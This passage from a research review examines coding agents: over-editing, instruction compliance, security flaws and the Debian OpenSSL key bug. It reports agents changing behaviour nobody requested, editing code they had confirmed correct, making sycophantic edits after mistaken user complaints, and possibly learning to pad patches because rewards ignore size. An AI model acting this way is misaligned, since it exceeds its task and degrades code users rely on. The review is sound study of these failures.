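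These percentages are averages of ratios, so a few extra lines in a small fix can raise them a lot. Suppose a developer changed 2 lines in one task and 50 in another, while an agent changed 8 and 44. The developer and the agent each changed 52 lines in total. But the agent's patch is 4 times the size of the developer's in the first task and 0.88 times in the second, which averages to 2.44 times, or 144 percent larger. Agents could therefore write bulky patches for small fixes without writing more code overall.

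Test files and leftover scripts also inflate the figures for some systems. In the most extreme system, from Z.ai, the average patch was more than 150 times the size of the developer's, and 320 of the 341 successful patches included such files. These files do not explain the median, because half of the systems included them in about seven or fewer successful patches.

Luo and colleagues also found that systems that explicitly told the model to keep changes small produced patches 209 percent larger than the developers', against 191 percent for systems without such an instruction. They conclude that prompts barely affect patch size. But the systems also differed in their models and tools, and people may have added the instruction because their system wrote large patches. Zhu, Lim and Kan changed only the instruction and found a clear reduction, which is better evidence that asking for small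 changes helps, at least for single functions.

Two other differences between the systems are suggestive. Systems that repeatedly revised their patches wrote patches 406 percent larger than the developers', compared with 96 percent larger for systems that did not. The systems that solved the most issues also wrote larger patches than those that solved the fewest.

### Reverting one block at a time

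A patch's size alone doesn't show whether the extra lines are useful. To test this, Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026), in *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, split each patch into blocks of neighbouring changed lines, reverted one block at a time, and reran the task's tests. They counted a block as needed if any test then failed and as unneeded if all the tests still passed. They reapplied each block before reverting the next.

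They illustrate the method with a function called `parse_date`, which crashes when it receives an empty string. It should return `None`, Python's value for "nothing", and the task's test checks for that. An agent submits a patch with four blocks:

| Block | Test after reverting it | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A check on the input's type | Passes | Unneeded |
| The return of `None` for an empty string | Fails | Needed |
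| A new name for a local variable | Passes | Unneeded |
| A debugging message | Passes | Unneeded |

One block in four is needed, so the patch has a necessity score of 0.25.

Because the method removes one block at a time, it can overcount or undercount unneeded blocks. If two checks each prevent the crash, removing either one causes no failure, so both count as unneeded even though the patch needs one of them. If an agent renames a variable in two separate blocks, reverting only one leaves the names inconsistent and the program fails. Both blocks then count as needed, although the renaming served no purpose.

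Goel and colleagues at Microsoft applied this to 7,660 successful runs by 18 models in GitHub's Copilot CLI harness. Of these, 6,728 were on SWE-bench Verified and 932 were on DeepSWE, a set of longer tasks, mostly feature requests, in five languages. The researchers graded the developers' patches in the same way.

On SWE-bench Verified, the median model changed 2.33 times as many lines as the developers. This figure includes the models' tests but not the developers', which the benchmark keeps in a separate patch. Outside test files, the ratio was 1.09. With documentation and comments also excluded, the median model changed somewhat less code than the developers, at a ratio of 0.86.

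Many reviewers would welcome the added tests. Goel and colleagues planted 1,962 small bugs in the patched code of 271 tasks. The agents' tests caught 68 percent of them, while the existing tests in the same files caught 46 percent. A good test makes the patch longer without changing existing behaviour, so it makes little sense to call adding one over-editing.

The agents' code was also about as necessary as the developers'. Agents scored 0.887 on average and developers 0.864. Of the 18 models, 11 scored significantly higher than the developers, and three versions of Gemini Flash scored significantly lower. On DeepSWE, agents scored 0.797 and developers 0.785. The same models got nearly the same results in other harnesses, including Claude Code and Codex.

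On SWE-bench Verified, about 11 percent of the code blocks in an average patch were unneeded. This average weights every patch equally, so it is lowered by the many patches with a single code block, which always counts as needed. Across all code blocks, about 26 percent of the agents' and 33 percent of the developers' were unneeded.

### A more thorough check reverses the comparison

A block that no test needs may still do something useful. Goel and colleagues had GPT-6.1 Sol write short programs that called the changed code with various inputs, and ran them with and without each unneeded block. The results differed for 89 percent of the blocks. For example, removing a block might make the code raise an error where it had previously continued. The other 11 percent, such as a check that repeats an earlier one, had no visible effect.

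They then ran the same programs on the developers' patches. For 36 percent of the agents' unneeded blocks, the developer's version behaved like the agent's full patch, so the block was probably part of a proper fix that the tests did not cover. For 45 percent, the developer's version behaved as if the block were absent, so the agent had changed behaviour that the developer left alone. These unrequested changes make up about a tenth of the agents' code blocks and are the study's strongest evidence of over-editing.

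With this information, the researchers could also count some blocks as needed that no test covered:

| A block is needed if removing it ... | Agents | Developers |
|---|---|---|
| makes a test fail | 0.887 | 0.864 |
| makes a test fail, or undoes a change in behaviour that the developer also made | 0.925 | 0.970 |
| makes a test fail, or changes behaviour in any way | 0.978 | 0.970 |

Under the second definition, the agents go from 2.3 points ahead of the developers to 4.5 points behind. This is the agents' worst result relative to the developers, but the definition favours developers by design. The standard for behaviour is the developer's own patch, so any block in it with a visible effect counts as needed. That is why the developers' score is the same in the last two rows. An agent that handled an unusual input sensibly, but differently from the developer, would lose points.

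The first definition has the opposite weakness, since it counts useful but untested code as waste. Neither comparison shows that agents are clearly better or worse than developers. The study has no human labels, so it doesn't show whether a reviewer would want to remove the flagged blocks.

### Changes in behaviour that tests miss

Tests check only the inputs that somebody thought of, so they can miss changes in behaviour when a model rewrites code. Dristi and Dwyer (2026), in *A Differential Fuzzing-Based Evaluation of Functional Equivalence in LLM-Generated Code Refactorings*, measured how much this matters for rewrites that should preserve behaviour. They asked six models to simplify small Python programs or make them faster, and to return a program unchanged if it could not be changed safely. They then ran the old and new versions on 1,000 or 2,000 automatically generated inputs and compared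 the results.

Depending on the model, between 19 and 35 percent of the rewritten programs gave a different result from the original for at least one input. The programs' existing tests missed about a fifth of these, or nearly 6 percent of all the rewrites. Tests missed a slightly larger share of the programs with different results in the collection with 21 tests per program than in the one with three.

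All six models, including GPT-4o, are now old, and the researchers asked for the rewrites, so the rates are a poor guide to how often a current agent changes behaviour by accident. The method is more useful than the numbers because it shows that a passing test suite is weak evidence that a rewrite is harmless. This applies even more to a rewrite that nobody requested and that a reviewer may not examine closely.

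### Why single functions and repositories give different results

Zhu, Lim and Kan found clear over-editing, while Goel and colleagues found agents roughly level with developers. Much of the difference comes from what they measured. Edit distance counts every departure from the smallest repair, including a valid alternative. The revert test counts an alternative as needed if the tests fail without it, but it also counts any unnecessary lines in the same block. If GPT-5.4's 60 lines formed one continuous block around the corrected line, reverting them would bring the bug back, and the whole block would count as needed. The necessity score alone would not reveal such bloated blocks, but these blocks cannot be very common on SWE-bench Verified, since the agents changed no more lines of code than the developers.

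The two studies also use different standards of comparison. The study of damaged functions compares each fix with the smallest possible repair, which is known because the damage was introduced on purpose. Most human programmers would probably change more than that sometimes. Goel and colleagues compare agents with developers, who also leave unneeded code.

How a model delivers its answer may also matter. In the function tests, the model had to return code in its reply, and a model writing out a whole function can easily change other lines. An agent usually edits a file by naming the lines to replace, so each further change takes extra work. An agent in a repository can also run the tests and see from the surrounding code how much checking is normal there. These explanations are plausible, but no experiment has isolated them.

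The studies have no model in common, and the models in the repository study are mostly newer. Giving the damaged functions to current agents inside a repository would help, as would applying the revert test to the repairs that Zhu, Lim and Kan collected.

### Where the habit may come from

Zhu, Lim and Kan describe over-editing as models misunderstanding the task. The models behave as if asked for robust code, when the developer wanted the original function with one fault removed. The effect of the added clause supports this, since the models could evidently make smaller repairs when asked, but it does not explain why they make larger ones by default. The following explanations are conjecture.

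One possible cause of these extra changes is training that rewards a model when its code passes tests it cannot see. An extra input check usually makes no difference, but sometimes it handles a case that a test covers. If the reward ignores the length of the patch, adding the check seldom lowers the reward, so the model learns to add it.

Zhu, Lim and Kan trained a small model to repair damaged code. When they rewarded only correct repairs, the model's average excess was 0.189 on kinds of damage it had not seen in training. When they also penalized excess edits, it was 0.050. Training on correctness alone therefore leaves excess edits in place, though these results do not show that such training causes them.

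Passing tests does not seem to fully explain why models add unneeded code, because the models that solve the most tasks don't consistently add the most. On DeepSWE, the correlation between a model's success rate and the necessity of its code is −0.59, so more successful models tend to add more unneeded code. On SWE-bench Verified, the correlation is close to zero. Some of the most successful models also made the smallest edits to the damaged functions.

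Human preferences could contribute too, since people who compare two answers may prefer the one that looks more thorough, especially if they judge the code by itself and won't have to maintain it. Models may also have had more practice writing functions from a description than changing one token of an existing function, which would fit the many repairs that solve the problem again from scratch.

Goel and colleagues traced every unneeded code block to the step in which the agent wrote it. They found that 83 percent came from steps in which the agent was writing what it presented as its solution. Only 4 percent came from exploring or debugging, so forgotten temporary code explains little of the excess. Differences between models also suggest that learning to program does not inevitably lead them to add unneeded code. Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash solved nearly the same share of SWE-bench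 Verified, but Gemini left 1.23 unneeded code blocks per task and Sonnet left 0.34.

### Training smaller edits and removing extra code

In their main training experiment, Zhu, Lim and Kan gave a working repair a reward of 0.1 minus its excess edit distance, and a failed repair a reward of −0.2. A working repair with an excess above 0.3 therefore scored lower than a failed one. The model still repaired 78 percent of the functions with unfamiliar kinds of damage, and its general programming ability did not decline.

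Training the model to imitate the smallest repairs worked much less well. The model then repaired 93 percent of the functions with familiar kinds of damage but only 46 percent of those with unfamiliar kinds, apparently because it had learned to undo particular kinds of damage. Its score on a general programming test also fell by 15 points.

The model trained with rewards also made smaller edits on real Java bugs, changing 35 tokens on average instead of 52. But it repaired only 7 percent of those bugs, about the same as before. The experiments used models with 4 to 14 billion parameters, so it is unclear how well the method would work for the much larger models in commercial agents.

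Another option is to shorten the patch afterwards. Luo and colleagues trained a separate model to do this and applied it to patches from four repair systems. It reduced the patches from 242 percent larger than the developers' to 4 percent larger, with little or no loss of solved issues. Asking Claude Sonnet 4.5 to shorten them instead reduced the number of solved issues by between 29 and 44 per system.

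Goel and colleagues asked agents to justify every block of code in their own patches and drop the ones they could not justify. About two thirds of the blocks the agents dropped were unneeded according to the stricter check, but the agents found only about a third of all the unneeded blocks. An automatic method removed any block that the agent's tests and the project's existing tests could pass without. It found two thirds of the unneeded blocks, but more than half of what it removed was needed, and 11 percent of the shortened patches no longer solved the task. Most of the blocks it wrongly removed handled cases that none of the available tests covered.

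## Records of agents' contributions to real projects

Many coding agents sign the changes they help write, so researchers can find their work in public projects. In these records, agents follow about 60 percent of the checkable instructions in context files, and maintainers accept most contributions made with an agent, often after revisions. However, the records rarely include the developer's request or the files the agent read, so they are much weaker evidence of why an agent wrote what it did.

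### Context-file instructions and later commits

A commit is a saved set of changes to a project. Voria and colleagues collected 6,541 commits by Copilot, Claude Code and Codex from 268 public projects, and matched each one with the version of the context file in effect at the time.

A language model extracted 14,902 statements from these files. Many can't be checked against a commit because they only describe the project, are too vague, or ask for actions that leave no trace in the committed files. For example, "Run the linter" is a clear instruction, but the finished code doesn't show whether the agent ran that style-checking program. The model judged 6,552 statements, or 44 percent, to be explicit, actionable and checkable. This is probably too many, since a researcher who reviewed a sample by hand found only 28 percent.

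For each of these instructions, another model wrote ten candidate programs to check compliance. It also invented ten pairs of commits, with one commit in each pair following the instruction and the other breaking it. The researchers kept a program if it handled at least two pairs correctly and its results largely matched another candidate's. This left programs for 4,123 instructions, about half of which applied to at least one real commit.

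On average, agents followed an instruction in 59.8 percent of the commits it applied to. But they were usually consistent about any given instruction. They always followed 54 percent of the instructions, never followed 37 percent, and sometimes followed the other 8 percent. This is partly because a quarter of the instructions applied to only one commit, but agents were also consistent about 86 percent of those that applied to at least five.

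| Kind of instruction | Instructions checked | Average compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Build and run | 62 | 69.9% |
| Implementation details | 1,022 | 63.6% |
| Documentation | 340 | 60.2% |
| Testing | 270 | 49.2% |
| Architecture | 40 | 38.2% |
| Development process | 50 | 34.0% |

Only the difference between implementation details and testing remained statistically significant when the researchers excluded instructions with few commits. Security instructions were hard to check, and only 18 of them produced a result. Copilot's average compliance was 66 percent, against 52 percent for Claude Code and 51 percent for Codex, but their context files contained different instructions.

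A researcher reviewed 94 of the checking programs and found that only 71 percent did what the instruction required. The most common mistake was to treat an example as a requirement. If a context file gave `test_orders.py` as an example of how to name test files, the program might require that exact name and report a violation in almost every commit. In addition, 62 percent of the programs reported compliance when a commit contained nothing relevant to check. The researchers excluded commits that touched no file of the right type, but a rule about database code in Python could still count as followed in a commit that changed unrelated Python code.

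Voria and colleagues call their compliance rates optimistic in one place but say elsewhere that they cannot quantify the net effect of these errors. Both kinds of error tend to make an instruction look as if it is always or never followed, so the programs may have caused some of the sharp split.

The programs examine whole files rather than only the changed lines, so the results do not separate the agent's new code from what was already there. An agent that makes one good edit in a file full of old violations may count as breaking the rule.

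The study also doesn't compare agents with and without the instructions, and agents would probably follow some of them anyway, such as a rule to use Python's usual naming style. The experiments with the small task manager added and removed a written rule, so they are better evidence that such rules change what agents write.

### Mocks as a possible trained idiom

If agents have learned an idiom from training, they should use it more often than other contributors to the same projects. One candidate is the mock, a stand-in for a real component during a test. Mocks make tests faster and easier to repeat, but they can hide faults, as with the warehouse stand-in that accepts any checksum.

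*Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (Hora and Robbes, 2026) examined 1.25 million commits from 2,168 projects that had files for coding agents. Among commits that changed tests, 36 percent of the agents' commits added mocks, compared with 26 percent of the others. The researchers detected mocks by searching newly added names for words like `mock`, `stub` and `fake`, which gave the correct result in 94 of 100 commits checked by hand.

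Much of the difference disappears when the researchers compare agents with other contributors to the same project. In projects with 10 to 49 agent commits, the median share was 27 percent for agents and 24 percent for others, which the researchers call a negligible effect. In projects with at least 50 agent commits, the medians were 36 and 28 percent, a small effect. Agents therefore seem modestly more inclined to add mocks, and part of the overall gap comes from which projects use agents most.

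The extra mocks were not necessarily a mistake. Agents may write more new tests, which usually need more new mocks than edits to existing tests do. But the study counts unsigned agent work as human, which could make the difference look smaller than it is.

A project's own rules also matter. Home Assistant, a home-automation system, tells agents to mock outside services, and agents added mocks in 61 of their 87 test commits there. They may have done so because of the instruction rather than out of habit. Browser Use, a tool for controlling web browsers, tells agents to "Never mock anything in tests, always use real objects!!", with an exception for language models. Hora and Robbes found only five agent commits that added mocks in this project, and two of them seemed to break the rule.

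### Pull requests that maintainers revised or refused

A pull request is a request for a project's maintainers to merge a set of commits. In *On the Use of Agentic Coding*, Watanabe, Li and colleagues (2025) studied 567 pull requests made with Claude Code in the two months after its release in February 2025. They compared these with 567 that the same developers had made in the same projects without it. Maintainers merged 83.8 percent of the Claude Code pull requests and 91.0 percent of the others.

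Of the merged pull requests, 45 percent of those made with Claude Code received further commits first, compared with 41 percent of the others. This difference was not statistically significant. The researchers sorted the revisions to the 214 Claude Code pull requests by type, and many had more than one:

| Kind of revision | Share of revised pull requests |
|---|---|
| Bug fixes | 47.7% |
| Documentation | 29.0% |
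| Restructuring | 27.1% |
| Code style | 23.4% |
| Project housekeeping | 21.0% |
| Tests | 16.4% |

Corrections to how the code worked were about twice as common as corrections to its style. The style corrections included changes to names, formatting and unused imports. Some of the restructuring also brought code into line with the project's design, so the style figure leaves out some changes made to follow the project's conventions.

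Watanabe and colleagues conclude that agents often do poorly on project-specific style rules. But they did not categorize the revisions to pull requests made without Claude Code, so the study cannot show whether those pull requests needed fewer style corrections. Some later commits may have been continued work rather than responses to reviewers. Claude helped write revisions in 41 percent of the revised pull requests.

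The refusals provide little evidence about conventions. Maintainers closed 92 of the Claude Code pull requests, 59 of them without an explanation. The most common known reason was that the project had chosen another solution, and five of the pull requests existed only to run automatic checks. Just four refusals concerned code quality. One refused pull request broke a convention by bypassing the project's own method of converting data for storage. Another broke the user interface, which is a correctness failure.

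### Passing the tests and being fit to merge

*Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), by METR, a research organization that measures what AI systems can do, reports that project maintainers would not merge roughly half of the AI agents' patches that passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified. Four maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest reviewed 296 patches by agents from mid-2024 to late 2025, according to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*.

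Maintainers do not always agree about human work either, so METR used human-written patches as a baseline. Suppose maintainers accept 80 percent of the human patches and 40 percent of the agents' patches. The adjusted rate for agents is 40/80, or 50 percent. METR's estimate of roughly half already includes this kind of adjustment.

According to daily.dev's summary of the study, the reasons for refusal included poor code quality, damage to other code and failure to do the main job. Only the first could include breaches of convention, and it also covers code that would be bad in any project. The other two are faults in behaviour that the tests missed. The estimate of roughly half therefore does not measure how often agents ignore a project's style.

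Maintainers merged 84 percent of the Claude Code pull requests but would refuse about half of the benchmark patches. One likely reason for the difference is that developers choose which of an agent's patches to submit and can improve them during review. In METR's study, agents could not respond to feedback, which METR gives as a reason not to treat the result as a fundamental limit on agents' ability.

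In the study by Watanabe and colleagues, only 46 percent of pull requests made with Claude Code were merged without further commits, but the share was also only 53 percent for those made without it. A low rate of immediate acceptance is therefore weak evidence against agents unless it is compared with the rate for humans.

### Large features in company codebases

*When Coding Agents Outpace Review* (Liu, Guan and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 43 tasks from established company codebases. This was a controlled test built from completed work, so it doesn't record what agents contributed in practice. But the tasks are much larger than most benchmark tasks, with a median of 1,465 changed lines in 15 files.

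The researchers wrote 750 acceptance criteria, which business experts checked. A language model judged whether each patch met them and agreed with a panel of technical reviewers about 95 percent of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest average score, 78 out of 100, but fully completed only 6 of the 43 tasks.

The changes the company originally accepted scored 98 on average. They came from conversations where a user and an agent worked through the task together, while the agents in the test received one complete description and no later feedback. This fits METR's caution about feedback. However, the comparison favours the original changes because the researchers used them to help write the criteria.

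Liu and colleagues rated code quality separately. Scores for naming ranged from about 90 to 96, while five leading models scored 52 to 58 for following conventions. This fits the tests of rule-following, in which agents easily copied patterns from nearby files but often missed rules that the code did not show. But the two ratings may not be equally strict, so the size of the gap means little.

Agents also did worse when they had to infer more of the requirements. The average score was 75.0 on tasks where less than a quarter of the criteria were indirect, and 56.8 where more than half were.

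Incomplete features and missing connections to the rest of the program accounted for 72 percent of the lost credit. For example, an agent might write a function to handle a new kind of request but never register it, so the program never calls it. Neither copying existing code nor preferring idioms learned in training fully explains these failures to finish the work.

### Helpers that agents write again

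An agent can also fail to fit into a codebase by duplicating an existing function. In the web shop, it might write a second password-hashing function instead of calling the shared one. Both would work, but if a developer later replaced the insecure MD5 hash in the shared function, the duplicate would still use it.

Watanabe and colleagues describe a Claude Code pull request in which several parts of a program had their own versions of the same start-up code, which a reviewer moved into a shared module. They also report that maintainers rejected another pull request because the project's existing themes could do the same job more simply.

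These examples show that the problem occurs, but not how often. The study counts removing duplicates together with other restructuring, so the 27 percent in the table is not a duplication rate. The start-up example doesn't show that a suitable helper existed before the agent began.

Incomplete searching is a plausible cause. In the company codebases, agents that failed to meet criteria had often not opened files that the researchers expected them to need. An agent is unlikely to reuse a function it has never seen, and functional tests rarely reveal a duplicate because both versions can give the right answer.

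### The same security flaws in separate applications

Records of merged pull requests are poor evidence of security, because a reviewer may merge a vulnerability without noticing it. *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026) selects security-related changes from 33,596 agent pull requests and examines their review times and merge decisions, which show how people handled the changes but not whether the code was secure.

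Help Net Security's *AI coding agents keep repeating decade-old security mistakes* reports on a test in which DryRun Security, which sells a code-review tool, examined code written by Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6, Codex with GPT-5.2, and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each agent built a browser game and a web application for family contacts and children's allergies, following instructions that gave no security guidance.

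The test covered only 30 pull requests, in new applications rather than established projects. DryRun's own tool found 143 security issues and flagged at least one vulnerability in 26 of the pull requests. The final scans of the six applications found 53 issues, so 143 is not the number of flaws that remained at the end. Some of the 53 may have been in the web application's starting code.

All three agents made some of the same mistakes. Their games checked logins on ordinary web requests but not on WebSocket connections, which stay open so that a browser and a server can keep exchanging messages. All three also left a fallback secret in the game's source code that an attacker could use to forge login tokens. In both applications, the agents wrote code to limit how many requests a user could send but never connected it to the program. This resembles the unregistered functions in the company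 tasks, but here the omission made the applications less secure.

The scan of the game's starting code found no issues, so the agents probably had no flawed example to copy at first. The same flaws appeared in code from three companies' models, which suggests that training is a separate source of such flaws. This also fits Rashidi's explanation that models tend to miss threats the request does not mention. But all three agents worked from the same specifications, so the lack of security requirements may have contributed to the shared omissions. The agents may also have copied their own earlier mistakes into later features, since each feature built on the previous ones.

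Copying is even harder to separate from habit in a real project. If an agent adds another MD5 password hash to the web shop, a log might record that the agent read the old code first, but it might have written the same flaw anyway. Testing this takes a controlled comparison like that of Sun and colleagues, because a project's history doesn't include what the agent would have written without the old code.

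Comparing many projects would not fully solve this problem. Agents might introduce more flaws in insecure projects because they copy existing ones, but those projects may also have riskier tasks or less careful reviewers. A flaw is easier to interpret if the project had no similar flaw before, because the agent cannot have copied it from the existing code.

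## Cases in which code that looked wrong was deliberate

In 2006, a Debian Linux maintainer removed code that a checking tool had flagged. For about 20 months, Debian systems then generated cryptographic keys that an attacker could guess. There appears to be little research on whether coding agents damage deliberately unusual code in the same way, but recent experiments show that models often judge correct code to be faulty and that agents often edit code that needs no change.

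### How Debian lost its random numbers

OpenSSL is a library that many programs use to encrypt connections and create keys. The security of those keys depends on how unpredictable its random numbers are. OpenSSL computed these numbers from an "entropy pool", into which it mixed unpredictable data from the computer. Cox (2008), in *Lessons from the Debian/OpenSSL Fiasco*, explains that adding more data to such a pool never hurts, even if the data is predictable. OpenSSL's developers therefore sometimes added blocks of memory that the program had not completely filled, in case the leftover contents were slightly unpredictable.

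This was a deliberate exception, because reading unfilled memory is usually a bug. Valgrind, a tool that finds memory errors, reports it as one. In April 2006, according to Edge (2008), in *Debian, OpenSSL, and a lack of cooperation*, a Debian user reported Valgrind warnings about OpenSSL's random number code. The warnings pointed to two places in one file:

```c
MD_Update(&m,buf,j);

#ifndef PURIFY
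MD_Update(&m,buf,j); /* purify complains */
#endif
```

Both places contain the same instruction, which mixes the contents of `buf` into the pool, but *Debian vulnerability has widespread effects* (Edge, 2008) explains that the two did very different jobs. The lower one was in `RAND_bytes`, the function that returns random numbers. It mixed in whatever the caller's memory held before the function overwrote it, so removing the instruction would hardly matter. The lines around it let developers switch it off when they used Purify, a tool similar to Valgrind. The upper one was in `RAND_add`, which added collected data to the pool. That data sometimes included unfilled memory, but also the real random data from the operating system.

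The maintainer quoted both lines on OpenSSL's developer mailing list, wrote that he had "no idea what effect this really has", and asked what people thought of removing them. Someone with an OpenSSL email address was in favour if it helped with debugging, and another subscriber agreed. After that, the maintainer removed the lines.

After that, the process ID was the only input to the pool that still varied, so the SSH key generator could produce only 32,767 different keys of any given type and length. OpenSSL had a safeguard that blocked random number generation when OpenSSL had collected too little data, but `RAND_add` still increased the safeguard's estimate of how much had been collected.

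In Debian's advisory, *New openssl packages fix predictable random number generator*, Weimer (2008) attributed the flaw to "an incorrect Debian-specific change" and told users to replace the affected keys. The flaw also affected computers that had never run the faulty version, because people had copied weak keys to them. Böck (2024), in *16 years of CVE-2008-0166*, checked 355,055 published email-signing keys and found that 855 still came from the broken generator, including keys used by Cisco and Oracle.

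Valgrind's warnings were accurate, and OpenSSL could have done without the uninitialized memory. The harm came from removing an ordinary, necessary line that handled both that memory and the real random data. According to Cox, the user who reported the warnings had proposed a correct fix. The maintainer rejected it because the warnings came from several parts of the program, which suggested that the fault was in the function they shared.

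Testing would probably not have caught the mistake. Cox points out that the numbers from any single run still looked random, and the problem appeared only when different runs produced the same numbers. A commenter on his article says Luciano Bello, who discovered the flaw, found it by accident when he needed many prime numbers and kept getting duplicates.

### Other code that looks like a mistake

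Cryptographic code often does more work than it seems to need. Suppose the web shop compares a secret token from a visitor with the stored one. The obvious code is `sent == stored`, but an ordinary comparison can stop at the first byte that differs, so it takes slightly longer when more of the opening bytes are right. An attacker who can measure this can guess the token one byte at a time. A 16-byte token then takes at most 16 × 256 = 4,096 guesses, each repeated to average out noise, instead of up to 256 to the 16th power. A constant-time comparison always checks every byte:

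```python
diff = 0
for x, y in zip(sent, stored):
    diff |= x ^ y
return diff == 0
```

Here `x ^ y` is zero only if the two bytes are equal, and `diff` stays above zero once any pair has differed. (The code assumes that both tokens have the same length.)

*SILENT* (2025), a study of how to detect attacks based on running time, traces them to a 1996 paper by Paul Kocher. To prevent them, constant-time programming forbids branches and memory addresses that depend on a secret. The resulting code can be hard to understand, as *Protecting Cryptographic Libraries against Side-Channel and Code-Reuse Attacks* (2024) notes, and may include dead code that serves only to make two paths take equally long. An agent that replaced the loop with `==` or deleted the dead code would not change any result, so functional tests would still pass and the automatic comparison of old and new programs that Dristi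 and Dwyer used would find no difference. Even a compiler can undo the protection by turning the code back into a branch.

Other odd code exists because programs elsewhere depend on it. Suppose the shop's first developer misspelled a field in the data that it sends to delivery companies:

```python
return {"order": order.id, "adress": order.address}
```

The delivery companies' programs now look for `adress`, so correcting the spelling would break them. For the same reason, the web header that identifies the page a visitor came from is permanently misspelled as `Referer`. If an agent corrected the shop's field and updated the shop's test to match, all the tests would pass, but the delivery companies' programs would still break. The warehouse's MD5 checksums and Tiktoken's recovery step for text that its encoder rejects exist for the same kind of reason.

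Some code is insecure on purpose. A security course may give its students a practice website that builds a query like this:

```python
query = "SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = '" + name + "'"
```

A line of code that would be a serious flaw in a web shop may be deliberate in a practice website that students are supposed to attack. A secure version would ruin the exercise. Companies that make vulnerability scanners keep similar files to check that their product flags them. If an agent repaired one of those files, the scanner's tests would fail and reveal the mistake, but a practice website may have no test that checks whether it is still vulnerable.

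### Models that reject correct code

An agent is more likely to damage such code if its model often flags correct code as faulty. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, measured this on more than 700 short programming tasks. They gave five models a description of what a function should do and either a correct or a buggy version, then asked whether the code met the description. The models could not run the code. In one prompt, the researchers asked only for a yes or no. In another they also asked for an explanation, and in the longest they asked for an explanation and, if the answer was no, a corrected version.

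These are the shares of correct functions that three of the models rejected. (MBPP, like HumanEval, is a set of short Python problems.)

| Model and problem set | Verdict only | With explanation | With explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, HumanEval | 26.2% | 58.5% | 73.2% |
| GPT-4o, MBPP | 35.9% | 74.1% | 87.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, HumanEval | 26.2% | 34.1% | 36.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, MBPP | 58.5% | 55.7% | 62.3% |
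| Gemini 2.0 Flash, HumanEval | 25.6% | 23.2% | 34.1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, MBPP | 34.7% | 35.1% | 39.6% |

On HumanEval, the longest prompt led GPT-4o to accept 4 fewer buggy functions but reject 77 more correct ones. The model had to give its verdict before writing any explanation or fix, so the request for a possible fix alone seems to have made rejection more likely. A coding agent is in a similar position, since its instructions usually ask it to change something.

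Jin and Chen also sorted 4,190 wrong rejections by the main reason in the model's output. In 48 percent, the reason was supposedly faulty logic, often without an input that would show the fault. Another 14 percent were based on an invented requirement. Complaints about style or speed were rare, so most of the rejections came from misjudging working code as broken rather than from preferring another way of writing it.

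*On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025) found that models systematically underrated the correctness of code written by humans, but not of code written by models. The paper suggests that human code looks less natural to a model. If so, models should be especially likely to underrate deliberately unusual code, though the study did not test this.

The models in these studies are mostly old, the functions are short, and an agent could have run the code to check whether it was wrong. Still, the results are a reason for caution about the high success rate Sun and colleagues found when agents reviewed their own vulnerable code, because a reviewer that rejects a third of correct functions would also find many real bugs.

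### Agents that act on mistaken reports

In *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*, Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026) tested agents that could run the code. They took 200 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, applied the official fix to each project, and then gave the agent the original bug report. The right response was to leave the program alone, though changes to tests, comments and documentation did not count against the agent. Agents still made unneeded changes to the program in 35 to 65 percent of cases, depending on the model.

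The wording of the request made a large difference. The table shows how often two of the agents correctly left the code alone:

| Instruction | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Bug report only | 65.0% | 60.5% |
| Edit the code to address the report | 56.5% | 36.5% |
| Reproduce the bug, then fix it | 65.5% | 47.5% |
| Reproduce the bug; if it is absent, say so and change nothing | 80.5% | 88.5% |

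Sonnet 4.6 was more likely to find that the bug was gone when it was told to reproduce it. It found this in about 80 percent of those runs, whether or not the instruction also said that changing nothing was acceptable. But it left the code alone much more often when the instruction included that permission. In some runs, therefore, the agent found that the code was correct and edited it anyway. Gloaguen and colleagues attribute this to training on tasks that nearly always require a change.

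The best instruction, which allowed agents to change nothing, also made them more likely to leave faulty code alone. In 150 other runs, the researchers applied a wrong fix instead of the official one, so the code still needed work. With only the bug report, Sonnet 4.6 left the code unchanged 71 percent of the time and GPT-5.4 mini 77 percent. With permission to change nothing, these figures rose to 81 and 94 percent. The agents' willingness to leave code alone evidently did not depend only on whether it was correct.

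Agents also edit correct code when users wrongly criticize it. *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents* (2026) found that standard agents edited source files after more than half of a user's mistaken complaints, and some of these edits broke working code. The researchers then had agents record, before replying, which requirements they had tested. With this record, an agent could ask the user for a failing example, and unneeded edits fell by 38 to 60 percent. Simply telling agents to stand firm worked badly, because one model then left the code unchanged after more than half of the valid bug reports it received mid-task.

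A real bug can also lead a model to make unneeded changes to the code around it. When Zhu, Lim and Kan tested models on damaged functions, the largest unneeded edits followed errors in slice bounds, the numbers that select part of a list. Models repaired 87 percent of the functions with these errors, so the bugs were not especially hard. The researchers suggest that such a small error can look like a sign of missing checks, which leads the model to treat the whole implementation as suspect. The extra edits are seldom neutral, since most of the unneeded code blocks that Goel and colleagues tested changed behaviour.

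None of these experiments involves a deliberate exception, and the best remedy in the stale-report test would be hard to apply to one. An agent can try to reproduce a reported crash and find that it no longer happens. The constant-time loop has no failure to reproduce, and an agent could truthfully confirm that the warehouse code uses MD5.

### Why reading the code may not be enough

Suppose a function in a web shop opens a shipping label with `open("/srv/labels/" + name)`. This is a path traversal flaw if `name` comes straight from a visitor, but it is safe if the only caller takes `name` from a fixed list. An agent that reads only this function can't tell which case applies.

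Ding, Fu and colleagues (2024) met this problem in *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models* when they checked whether functions in several research datasets were really vulnerable. Their reviewers, who included a senior security expert, read each function before and after the fix, the commit message, and the developers' discussions where available. In some cases they still could not call any single function vulnerable, because the vulnerability was spread across several.

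In the same study, GPT-4 did no better than chance at telling vulnerable functions from their fixed versions. Current models are far more capable, but a better model still cannot recover information missing from what it reads. It can open more files, which would settle the shipping label case, but the reason for the warehouse's checksum may not be in any file, because the program that requires it belongs to another company.

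### Comments, tests, history and suppression markers

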